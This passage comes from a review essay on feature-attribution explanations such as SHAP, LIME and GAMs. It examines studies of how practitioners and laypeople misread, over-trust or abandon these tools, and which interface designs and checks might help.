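Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and one of the gradient methods only 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, another third were that an explanation better matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Only the first group of reasons has much to do with faithfulness, and a more recent publication date is weak evidence of it. The researchers didn't know which explanation was right either, so they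 couldn't measure how often participants chose wrongly.

The paper reports that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements, but this figure comes from only 14 people who said they met the problem at work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, practitioners said they valued faithfulness and simplicity most. But people have to judge explanations by something they can observe, and that is often agreement with their own beliefs. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), educators comparing explanations of student performance strongly preferred SHAP in one case and LIME in another, apparently because they picked whichever matched their views about what makes students succeed. These educators were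 not machine-learning practitioners, but practitioners probably face much the same temptation.

Later work has found disagreement even when the method stays fixed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares SHAP explanations for different types of model that made the same predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. In one example, a decision-tree model and a linear model both rate a defendant high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions in one and age in the other. Each explanation can still be faithful to its own model.

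Other researchers have tried to reduce the disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that the methods agree more. This gives practitioners more consistent explanations, but agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the model has been trained to produce it. *GRANITE* (2026) instead looks for regions of the data where the methods already agree, and traces the remaining disagreements to how the methods treat dependent inputs and interactions.

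### How far the defence of attributions goes

Defenders of these methods reply that the methods give sound answers to narrow questions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method depends on choices such as what it means for an input to be absent and what reference case to compare with. Methods based on different choices answer different questions, so it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report these choices alongside the scores, and they offer a ten-item checklist for doing so.

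I think this is right about much of the evidence. Age scored 0.20 in the two-input example and 0.233 in the three-input one, and both are correct ways to divide credit among the inputs listed. Caraker and colleagues say their theorem is not a criticism of SHAP, which computes the right values for each model. Even Kumar and colleagues accept Shapley scores in narrow settings with a clear interpretation. In a linear model with independent inputs, for example, an input's score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is close to what most people would expect.

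The defence doesn't cover everything. Fast versions of SHAP can depart from the theory, and Leblanc cites a finding that TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees, can give a non-zero score to an input with no influence on the prediction. The larger problem is that practitioners seldom need the answer to the narrow question. They want to know whether a model relies on a hospital tag, whether an applicant should reduce her debt, or whether the company can deploy. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a correct attribution can fail to answer questions like the first two. A checklist would help a practitioner notice this, but I doubt it would help a manager who receives one sentence about the top three inputs.

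### Checks a practitioner can run

Randomization tests are an easy way to detect explanation methods that ignore the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a model's learned weights with random ones and comparing the explanations before and after. If the explanations barely change, they can't be describing what the model learned. A related test retrains the model on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), such tests showed that Guided Backpropagation, a popular way of making saliency maps, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data used, and that the same method passed on specially designed images. Even when a method passes, its explanations may respond to changes in the model but still describe it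 incorrectly.

Planting a fault is a more demanding test. The practitioner adds a cue to the training data, confirms that a model trained on that data relies on it, and runs the tool on cases that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing the attribution for the class that the cue predicts. She should also run the tool on the same cases with a sound model to count false alarms. These tests show whether the tool can find that type of fault when she is looking for it, but it may still miss other types. For example, a tool that detects a tag added to images may not detect blur.

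Comparing methods takes little extra work. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement as a warning not to trust a single explanation without further checks, but adds that methods in close agreement can all be wrong. For example, LIME and KernelSHAP both run the model on altered inputs, so unrealistic inputs could mislead both. Retraining with several random seeds tests whether a ranking would stay the same in another run. Neither a stable nor an unstable result settles whether the ranking is faithful to the model in use.

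For a specific question, it is often best to query the model directly instead of using an attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated queries can outperform more complex attribution methods once the user has defined the task. To test the jump at 38, a data scientist can take a few hundred people, set their ages to 37, 38 and 39, and compare the predictions. This takes minutes and doesn't require a theory of how to divide credit among features. However, she has to think of the question first, and some altered cases may be unrealistic, such as a 37-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The queries would show her that the model favours 38-year-olds, but she would have to go back to the data to learn that somebody had altered the ages.

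## Over-reliance and under-use among data scientists

Kaur and colleagues tested whether data scientists shown a chart of a model's predictions jumping at age 38 would become suspicious on their own. Someone who already suspects a problem at 38 can easily compare the predictions at 37, 38 and 39. The researchers watched 11 people use interpretability tools and then surveyed 197.

### The observed sessions

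All 11 participants worked for one large technology company, as machine-learning researchers, applied data scientists or interns. Each received a notebook (an interactive document for running code) with the census data, a trained model and an interpretability tool, along with a printed tutorial on the tool. Six used a GAM and five used SHAP on a LightGBM model. After exploring on their own, they answered ten questions, six of which touched on problems the researchers had built into the exercise. The researchers marked generously, counting an answer as finding a problem if it mentioned any confusion, suspicion or need for more testing.

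| Problem | What participants had to notice | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | 20 misclassified people can't show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing values | The jump at age 38 is suspicious | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Two inputs both record education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bands | Someone has cut weekly hours into bands such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
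| Duplicate names | Three labels all mean "federal employee" | 1 of 11 |

Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, and much of that average came from the two easiest. The question about old data hinted strongly at its answer, and having to improve a model from 20 cases gave participants reason to wonder whether 20 was enough. The other four problems were faults in the data that participants had to notice unprompted, and they found an average of one of the four.

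They were fairly confident all the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0. Average confidence fell below 5 only on the question about the 20 misclassified people. So participants lowered their confidence when a task looked impossible, but not when a faulty chart looked like an ordinary result.

The jump at 38 shows how people explained a fault away. The researchers asked only how age related to income. One GAM user saw that 38 had the strongest positive effect and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart described the model faithfully, so this person was right that the model favoured 38-year-olds, but made the mistake of not asking why a model would learn that.

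A SHAP user was more careful and ran several tests on the data. This participant concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" and reported a confidence of 7, the maximum. But the test used the same altered data that the model had learned from, so it was likely to agree with SHAP whether or not the ages were real. Counting the people aged exactly 38 would have been more revealing.

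Two participants gave up on their tools instead. One, a GAM user, objected that the software offered a visualization but no interpretation. The other became sceptical of SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated the scores. This participant also noticed that the axis ranges differed between charts, and asked of one local explanation, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" The participant eventually decided that the tool showed little that a person couldn't infer without it.

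Kaur and colleagues count both cases as disuse, or under-use. The complaint about the axes was fair, and many participants who missed the mismatch misjudged how much each input contributed. But giving up on SHAP altogether meant losing the age plot, which was accurate and showed the jump.

### Reasons for trust unrelated to accuracy

Several participants trusted the tools because other people used them. The SHAP user who had tested the means reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted they did not fully understand SHAP values, but assumed that such a popular tool displayed them for a good reason. The GAM user who had accepted the jump at 38 was impressed by the charts. They had worked with nothing else that displayed a model that way, and the apparent transparency increased their trust.

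A package's popularity is some reason to trust its calculation, because many users have had the chance to find its bugs. But it doesn't show whether the ages in this dataset are real, or whether this user has read this chart correctly.

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, nearly half of the respondents had chosen a method for its popularity, which suggests that the habit has lasted. About a quarter either had not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were. The most common check, which 44% used, was to compare an explanation with expert knowledge, which mainly tests whether the explanation is plausible. Only 35% used any quantitative measure. Even so, about three-quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that practitioners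 can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

### The survey with rearranged names

Kaur and colleagues recruited survey respondents through company mailing lists and social media, and kept 197 of 253 responses after removing gibberish and copied text. Respondents couldn't explore the data themselves, so they saw the results of commands that people in the observed sessions had commonly run. They answered questions about the charts, rated the model and described how they would present it to a customer.

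The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Two groups saw the true charts, 49 people with GAM charts and 51 with SHAP charts. The other two groups, 51 people with GAM charts and 46 with SHAP charts, saw global and local explanations in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important and vice versa. If people trust a tool merely because it produces charts, the nonsensical charts should have worked about as well as the real ones.

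The researchers had registered eight outcomes in advance. In the table, "no difference" means no statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Scrambled charts compared with true ones | GAM users compared with SHAP users |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at reading the charts | No difference | Higher |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | No difference | Higher |
| Mental effort | No difference | Lower |
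| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference | No difference |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower | Lower, but only with scrambled charts |
| Rating of readiness for deployment | No difference | No difference |
| Voiced suspicion of the data or model | No difference | No difference |
| Voiced suspicion of the tool | No difference | No difference |

Respondents reacted to the scrambled charts by doubting the model instead of the explanation. The models were the same for everyone, and only the charts were wrong. Over-reliance on an unfaithful explanation should produce this result, because a respondent who believed a scrambled chart would conclude that the model relied on the wrong inputs and think less of it.

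In *We Need a Human-Centered Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan summarised the experiment, which she had co-authored, as lowering confidence in the explanations, but the original paper reports a drop in confidence in the model.

The "no difference" entries do not rule out small effects on deployment ratings, because an experiment with about 50 people per group can reliably detect only a gap of roughly half a standard deviation or more. The researchers also made dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two could have come out significant by chance, though the drop in confidence in the model was too strong to be one of those.

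The advantage for GAMs is an advantage of one software package over another. The packages draw their charts differently and explained different models, though the models were about equally accurate. Still, the users who read their charts better were also more sceptical of the model when the charts made no sense.

### What the score axis means

Each chart had an axis for the score, labelled "Score" for GAMs and "Shap value" for SHAP. The researchers asked respondents to say in their own words what it represented.

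| Description of the score axis | Local explanation | GAM curve or SHAP dependence plot | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Accurate but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Many of the people in the bottom row thought that the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers in the data. For a yes-or-no question, a GAM score is in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. If the age curve is 0.5 at age 38, being 38 multiplies the odds of being a high earner by about 1.65, which raises a probability of 20% to 29%. A reader who mistakes the score for a prediction would think that half of all 38-year-olds are high earners.

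These percentages probably understate what people understood. Writing a definition is harder than reading a chart, and someone 40 minutes into a survey may copy the axis title just to finish. A person can also pick out the third most important input without knowing the units of the bars. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they struggled to separate a general grasp of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores. But tiredness doesn't explain why some respondents also expected the tools to do things that no interpretability tool could do at the time, such as automatically checking a dataset for social bias.

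### What respondents would tell a customer

Of the respondents, 67.5% rated the model above the midpoint for deployment, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% gave low ratings. Most who gave high ratings relied on intuition from earlier projects. One said that the performance figures seemed good and that experience with such figures was reason enough to deploy the model and see whether it worked. Some of this group would have tried to persuade a customer by asking them to trust the respondent's judgment.

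Others would have shown the customer the charts, with a story that made sense of them. One respondent, who had seen true SHAP charts, thought that the model "correctly" favoured widowed people because they were likely to have inherited assets. Another found it sensible that having a college education, working full-time in the private sector, being married to a civilian and being white should indicate high income. This respondent had seen scrambled charts, and was therefore justifying a pattern that the researchers had made up.

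The people who used the tools to look for problems tended to argue against deployment. One asked, "What the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another asked why marital status was the top predictor, and whether that meant approving loans for married people and refusing them to single people.

These answers are the study's closest evidence about decision-makers. They suggest that a customer may hear a confident story from someone who has not understood the chart behind it. But the paper does not report how many respondents chose each approach, and nobody tested the answers on real customers, so we don't know whether a customer would have believed the story about widows or questioned it.

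### Whether this was over-trust

In the observed sessions, people drew conclusions that the charts did not support, which is direct evidence of over-reliance. The claim that they did so because they trusted the tools too much is an inference, and some of the evidence fits it poorly.

On the standard 12-statement trust questionnaire, the 11 participants scored 3.70 out of 7 before using the tools and 3.90 afterwards, both slightly below the midpoint. Those who praised SHAP's popularity clearly trusted it, but others may have missed faults because they were hurried or didn't know what normal census data look like.

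In the survey, respondents who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. Those who read the charts more accurately also gave the model lower deployment ratings. The researchers had not preregistered either analysis, but both suggest that some respondents knew how far to trust their own reading.

The study also had no comparison group working without a tool. People given just the raw data and the accuracy figures might have found even fewer faults, which would mean the charts helped. They might also have rated the model just as ready for deployment. Kaur (2024) later ran an experiment with such a group.

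Without that comparison, the unchanged deployment ratings are ambiguous. Respondents may have over-relied on the charts, finding any chart reassuring, even a nonsensical one. Or they may have under-used them, largely ignoring the charts and judging the model by its accuracy, as the person with the good performance figures seems to have done. The written answers contain examples of both.

The setting was also artificial. Participants had not collected the data or built the model, they had about an hour for the task, and nobody would be harmed if the model was bad. Someone who spends weeks on a project might notice an unusual number of 38-year-olds long before opening SHAP. The interview sample came from one company and included only people the researchers could meet in person. Kaur and colleagues say they can't be certain their setting was realistic enough, and that a longer study might reveal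 different behaviour.

### The Delft study

Baghele (2021), in *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, repeated the observed sessions for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, in partnership with the bank ING. Ten data scientists used either SHAP or a GAM on a model that predicted whether homeowners would keep up repayments on a credit line. Baghele planted a similar jump by replacing the average age of credit accounts with the dataset mean, 78 months, for a tenth of the reliable borrowers.

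Nine of the ten noticed the jump, compared with four of the eleven in the earlier study. They were also much less willing to deploy the model, with an average rating of 2.85 out of 7. None gave popularity as a reason for trusting the tool.

These data scientists did slightly worse than Kaur and colleagues' participants on the other problems that the two studies shared, which suggests that they were not simply better at using the tools. One noticed the duplicate names, one the arbitrary bands, two the redundant inputs and four the shortage of cases. On average they found two of seven problems. They were more cautious about the model than Kaur and colleagues' participants, but they had not seen much more of what was wrong with it, and some of their caution had other causes, such as the model's low accuracy. Yet their average trust in the tools was higher, at 4.33 before the session and 4.18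 after it.

Baghele reports that under-use was the most common pattern, seen in five participants, while three showed weak signs of misuse. This differs from the earlier study partly because he counted it as disuse when someone noticed a problem but did not pursue it. One GAM user said that the credit-history curve made sense, found the jump interesting and wondered aloud why it happened, then gave the maximum rating of 7 both for understanding the explanation and for finding it reasonable. Baghele lists this as disuse, but it closely resembles a case that Kaur and colleagues quote as misuse in the earlier study, where a GAM user was "not sure why" 38 mattered but accepted it. Accepting a chart with full confidence despite an unexplained jump is better described as over-reliance.

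The greater success with the jump itself needs another explanation. Baghele asked people to think aloud, so he heard passing doubts that a written answer might have left out. Three of the four people in his preliminary interviews said they routinely looked for anomalies in their data. Inputs such as the average age of credit accounts are also less familiar than age or education, which makes it harder to invent a reason for a strange result. Baghele suspected that easier inputs would have led to more misuse. Experience may matter as well, since Naqvi and colleagues found that experts were more cautious with these tools than novices. The study can't separate these causes, because it had ten participants and one researcher analysed all the interviews.

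Four of the ten data scientists wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether an explanation made sense. Baghele welcomes this, and it would catch some faults. A lending manager could probably say that there is no reason for exactly 78 months to make a borrower safer. But the manager could not tell whether the chart described the model correctly, and might approve a false explanation that matched the bank's experience. No managers took part in the study, so the thesis shows only that some data scientists would like their help.

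### Practitioners who distrust the tools

Some practitioners distrust explanation tools. Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, interviewed 42 people about problems in the machine-learning systems they had worked on, and analysed 36 of the interviews. Three interviewees were wary of explanation tools because the results did not always make sense. One had seen a Shapley value show a positive contribution for an input when she expected a negative one, and said that the method "produces more questions than answers". Another thought that explanations got worse as the number of inputs grew. A third cited published research on faulty Shapley explanations. One practitioner had preferred a readable model to an explanation tool for an application that faced regulation.

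Four interviewees said it was hard to explain results to people without technical knowledge, and only one used explanation techniques in a live system to increase users' trust. That person's team, which predicted house prices, also showed users the prices of similar houses on the market. Another interviewee recommended telling users how often the model had been right on similar cases. Such comparisons help someone decide whether to believe a prediction, but they would not reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a false jump at 38.

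Three sceptics in 36 interviews don't show how common distrust is. The researchers asked open questions about quality problems, so someone who was content with SHAP had little reason to mention it. When Côté and colleagues later surveyed 21 practitioners about the 18 problems on their list, they classed unreliable explanations among the 13 more frequent ones.

Over-reliance in the experiments is compatible with distrust in the interviews because the interviewees had firmer expectations about their data. Kaur and colleagues' participants were working with an unfamiliar dataset and had few firm expectations about it, so they could find a reason for almost anything the chart showed. The practitioners Côté and colleagues interviewed were discussing their own projects. They had strong views on which inputs should raise or lower a prediction, and they doubted the tool when it contradicted those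 views.

Both groups seem to have judged the explanation by whether it made sense to them, which doesn't show whether it is faithful to the model. The practitioner who saw an unexpected positive contribution may have found an error in the Shapley calculation, or the model may have learned something wrong and the explanation she distrusted had correctly shown it. She could have checked by changing that input and watching the prediction.

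## Good-enough understanding and the design of the interface

Changing one input and seeing how the prediction responds takes a few minutes, but people often stop investigating once an explanation seems good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". It is part of his theory of bounded rationality, which holds that people behave rationally within the limits of their time, information and mental capacity. They look for an option that meets their standards and then stop, rather than comparing every option to find the best. For example, someone ordering dinner through an app may choose the most popular dish without reading the rest of the menu.

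Satisficing relies on a rule of thumb, and it works well when that rule is sound. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, give the example of a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. A practitioner has to find a change that would make the model predict death instead of survival for a 37-year-old passenger. Cutting the fare from $52.55 to $10 seems a good answer because cheap tickets went with cabins on the lower decks, and it does change the prediction. Raising the age to 70 seems just as good because older passengers were less likely to survive, but the model would still predict survival because this passenger was travelling first class.

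### An experiment with and without tools

Kaur and colleagues suspected that ready-made explanations encourage practitioners to stop too early. They recruited 119 people, mostly data scientists, engineers, researchers and developers, through social media, messaging platforms and mailing lists. Participants averaged a little over three years of machine-learning practice. Each received a notebook with the 1994 census data, including the false ages of 38 and the duplicated education column, and answered five multiple-choice questions about which input to remove from the model, which ages were most likely to have a high income, what the model predicted for one person, why its prediction for another was wrong, and which change would flip its prediction for a third.

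The control group had an opaque model and no built-in explanations, so they had to write code for any chart they wanted. One group saw the standard charts for a GAM, and another saw those for SHAP on an opaque model. The last two groups used interactive tools built on those same models, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard for the GAM and Google's What-If Tool for SHAP. In both tools, users can filter the data, edit a person's details and see how the prediction changes. Everyone could open one hint per question. The control group's hints included code for ranking the inputs and a link to software that explains single predictions, so they could also get explanations, but with more effort.

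Before collecting data, the researchers registered ten predictions. Five were that people with static charts would spend less time and effort, use fewer hints, get fewer answers right and favour plausible answers. The other five were about the interactive tools, which they expected to make people spend longer and answer more accurately.

| Average per person | No tool | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
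|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
| Minutes on the five questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Answers correct | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Reported effort, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used, out of 5 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

People without a tool got about three of the five questions right, and people with one got about two. The paper's abstract says tool users were 17% less accurate, but the gap is about 17 percentage points, which is more than a quarter of the control group's score. All five predictions about static charts held, but none of the five about interactive tools did.

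One question shows what participants were choosing between. It displayed a local explanation of one person's prediction with the prediction itself cropped out, and asked what the model had predicted and why. (The control group saw this chart only if they opened the hint.)

| Answer offered | How the researchers classed it |
|---|---|
| High income, because the positive influences outweigh the negative ones | Accurate |
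| High income, because this person's values are ones that raise income in the dependence plots | Plausible and accurate |
| Low income, because the intercept has a large negative influence | Wrong, but suggested by the chart |
| Low income, because this person has never married | Wrong, but suggested by common beliefs about income |
| Low income, because the negative influences outweigh the positive ones | Wrong |

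The intercept is the model's starting value, which is the same for everyone. A reader who glances at the chart may notice only the intercept's strong negative influence, although the answer depends on the sum of all the bars.

Two of the five answers counted as correct, so someone guessing at random would score 40% on average. The paper's counts show how close the tool users came to that score.

| Kind of answer | Expected from guessing | No tool | Any of the four tools |
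|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 59% | 42% |
| Wrong but tempting | 40% | 35% | 43% |
| Wrong, not written to tempt | 20% | 6% | 15% |

The tool users probably weren't choosing at random, but on average their tools helped them little with these questions. The table also doesn't fit the researchers' explanation well. If people were settling for answers that seemed good enough, most of their extra mistakes should have been tempting ones, but tempting mistakes rose by about 7 points and other mistakes by nearly 10. Some of the supposedly untempting answers may have been tempting too, though. In the example, someone who added up the bars carelessly could easily have picked the last answer.

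### Why the dashboards did not help

People who used the interactive tools reported more effort than people who used static charts and opened more than twice as many hints, but they spent no longer on the questions and got no more of them right. They also gave their tools the lowest usability ratings and had the least accurate idea of what the tools could do. One complained that a small change took too many clicks. Another found the What-If Tool's colours, words and toggles so burdensome that getting an insight hardly seemed worth the effort. Some people gave up on most of the features and used the tool to confirm what they already believed.

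Kaur and colleagues call this mode "surviving", meaning high effort in little time. The effort score comes from NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire that also asks about frustration, so some of the reported effort may have been annoyance.

People with static charts, by contrast, found them easy, felt they had understood everything quickly, and said the results matched common sense. This seems to have discouraged them from exploring further. The control group read documentation and wrote code far more often, and the researchers think this moderate amount of work kept them engaged. Across all 119 people, those with more correct answers tended to be less confident in their answers, more suspicious of the data and less willing to use the model in practice. Each of these correlations was only 0.25 to 0.30 in size, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

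The experiment is weaker evidence against interactivity in general. Each group had 22 to 25 people, so it could easily have missed a ten-point difference between a dashboard and a static chart. It also tested two products, which participants had a few minutes to learn. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, found mixed results on whether interactive explanations improve understanding.

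### Whether this was satisficing

The researchers treat spending less time and effort as a sign of satisficing, or settling for a good-enough understanding. They conclude that people with static charts satisficed, because these people spent less of both and got fewer answers right.

Time is a doubtful sign, because a tool is supposed to save time. The control group spent part of its 19.7 minutes writing code that nobody else had to write. Times in that group also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.3 minutes. Since nobody can take less than zero minutes, a spread that wide suggests that a few people took very long and many others were much quicker than the average. The paper doesn't report whether the slower people were the ones who answered correctly. The researchers also say they had trouble measuring how long people explored the data before answering.

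All four comparisons depend on the same 25 people in the control group. If they were unusually able, every tool would look worse than it is. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the accuracy gap between the control and SHAP groups, which is nearly four times its standard error. Dropouts are a more serious worry. The researchers added hints to the control condition because they feared people would find it too hard and leave. If the least patient people left, those who stayed would have been more careful than the average tool user. The final groups were almost equal in size, which is evidence against heavy dropout, but the researchers don't report how many people quit each group.

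The answer options probably inflated the errors. The researchers wrote the tempting answers from their own intuitions about income and from mistakes common in pilot sessions. At work, a data scientist doesn't choose from a list that includes three wrong explanations. She might still think of "never married" on her own, but she might also say that she doesn't know.

Participants received a $25 gift card however well they did, so they all had an incentive to finish quickly. The control group still took longer on average than the others, which gives some support to the satisficing account. Having a chart ready seems to have made it easier to stop.

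The account is also very flexible. It attributes poor answers to too little effort when people use static charts and to too much effort when they use dashboards, and the researchers added the second part after their prediction about dashboards failed. They acknowledge that they can't be sure their measures reflect bounded rationality in practice. The experiment does support the claim that practitioners who had to find their own explanations, with hints, understood the model better than those who received ready-made ones. It provides much less evidence about why, and other researchers have offered accounts that fit the result about as well.

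### The cost of checking

People may weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five experiments with 731 lay crowdworkers. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and a suggestion from a simulated AI system that was right about 80% of the time. Some also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

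The researchers don't write their theory as a formula, but a simple version is that checking is worthwhile when

p × b > c

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, b is what the person gains by catching the error, and c is the cost of checking. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, a reliable check is worth 10 cents per maze. If a correct answer earns 1 cent, the check is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother.

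The results mostly fitted the predictions. Highlighted paths made no clear difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, where following a line was much easier than solving the maze alone. Written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace for themselves, worked no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. In the fourth experiment, 114 people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid 1 cent. In the fifth, people would give up more of their earnings for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

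Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people can follow a highlighted path to see whether the exit is right, but they can't tell from a SHAP chart whether the prediction is right. To check what a chart suggests, a practitioner usually has to query the model or look through the data. On this view, the charts in the 2024 experiment made it easier to produce an answer without making it much easier to check one.

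This suggests building the check into the tool, for instance with a button that compares predictions at ages 37, 38 and 39. The What-If Tool already lets users edit someone's age and see the new prediction, but its users did no better than people using other tools. Checking still takes effort, partly because users have to think of the question and find the right control. Higher stakes might help, but Kaur and colleagues expect that only a large bonus would influence practitioners with full-time jobs, and they didn't test one.

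### Feeling that one understands

People may also stop because they believe they have understood. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original studies, people rated how well they understood everyday things such as bicycles, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain them.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in 40 people supervised by video and 107 crowdworkers. Most had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants played a private lender looking at 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, with each cell shaded red or blue by its SHAP score. They explored the table, wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and then saw their results. After each step they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

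| Average rating of own understanding | Crowdworkers | Supervised group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The SHAP scores made the crowdworkers feel that they understood more. They then got 2.66 of the eight questions right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing and 2.85 for the supervised group. By the end, the crowdworkers rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation.

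Some of this is an ordinary reaction to a bad mark. The classic sign of the illusion is that people's ratings fall when they try to explain something, before they learn how they did. That happened in the supervised group, but the crowdworkers' drop at this step was not statistically significant. The researchers also had no group that took the test without SHAP scores, so they can't say whether the explanations improved people's answers as well as their confidence.

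Satisficing and the illusion can easily occur together, since people who think they already understand a model have no reason to keep looking. But someone who deliberately settles for a rough understanding knows it is rough and could tell her manager so, while someone under the illusion would pass it on as solid.

### Reading in what the chart leaves out

A third account is that people read a chart correctly but then draw conclusions about things it doesn't show. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 online participants four kinds of explanation, all faithful to a simple model. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it conveyed and one about something it left unspecified. They best understood feature importance and a map of the model's decisions, but they also over-interpreted these two most often. Participants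 who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

A later study by some of the same researchers shows how the misreading happens. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. All nine could use a SHAP chart to name the inputs that mattered most for one applicant, but four also thought it showed which way to change an input. One reasoned that because three inputs had contributed negatively, their values must be low and the applicant should raise them. Kumar and colleagues' counterexample, in which raising an input with a positive score lowers the prediction, shows why such advice can fail. All nine also misread curves showing how one applicant's prediction would change with each input, taking the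 shape or steepness of a curve as a sign of how important that input was to the current prediction.

The researchers call such explanations "leaky", because reading them correctly depends on details of the method that the chart doesn't show. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the mistakes in their interviews, since each lasted 70 to 90 minutes and the interviewer asked for the reasoning behind every answer. The questions may have encouraged some mistakes, since "which three features had the biggest impact?" implies that the chart contains an answer. Even so, if practitioners make the same kind of error, giving them more time or a larger bonus won't correct it unless they also learn what the chart can't show.

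### Showing people the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how a model works, as designers often assume. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight inputs, with its formula either shown or hidden, and the fifth had no model. The predictions for each apartment were identical in all four versions of the model, so any difference in behaviour between those groups came from how the researchers presented it.

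People who saw the two-input formula were best at working out what the model would predict. But they didn't follow the model's predictions any more closely than other people did on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped them. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who couldn't.

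The researchers suspected that the formula overloaded people with detail and kept them from noticing the odd apartments. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that these apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

These people were pricing apartments, whereas a data scientist examining a GAM is judging the model itself, so she needs to see inside it. But a full set of curves can distract her from the one that matters. If the note worked because it directed attention, a tool might do something similar by flagging sudden jumps in a curve, such as the one at 38. Nobody in these studies tried that with practitioners.

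### Asking for a judgment first

In the third apartment experiment, people estimated the price before they saw the model and then revised their estimate. Those who could see the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than similar participants had been in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think making an estimate first may have helped people notice the unusual apartments, though they didn't compare the two procedures in a single experiment.

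Other researchers have built interfaces that slow people down with what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, such as making users wait before an explanation appears. The best-known test is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which laypeople judged photographs of food. As Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise it, the devices made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

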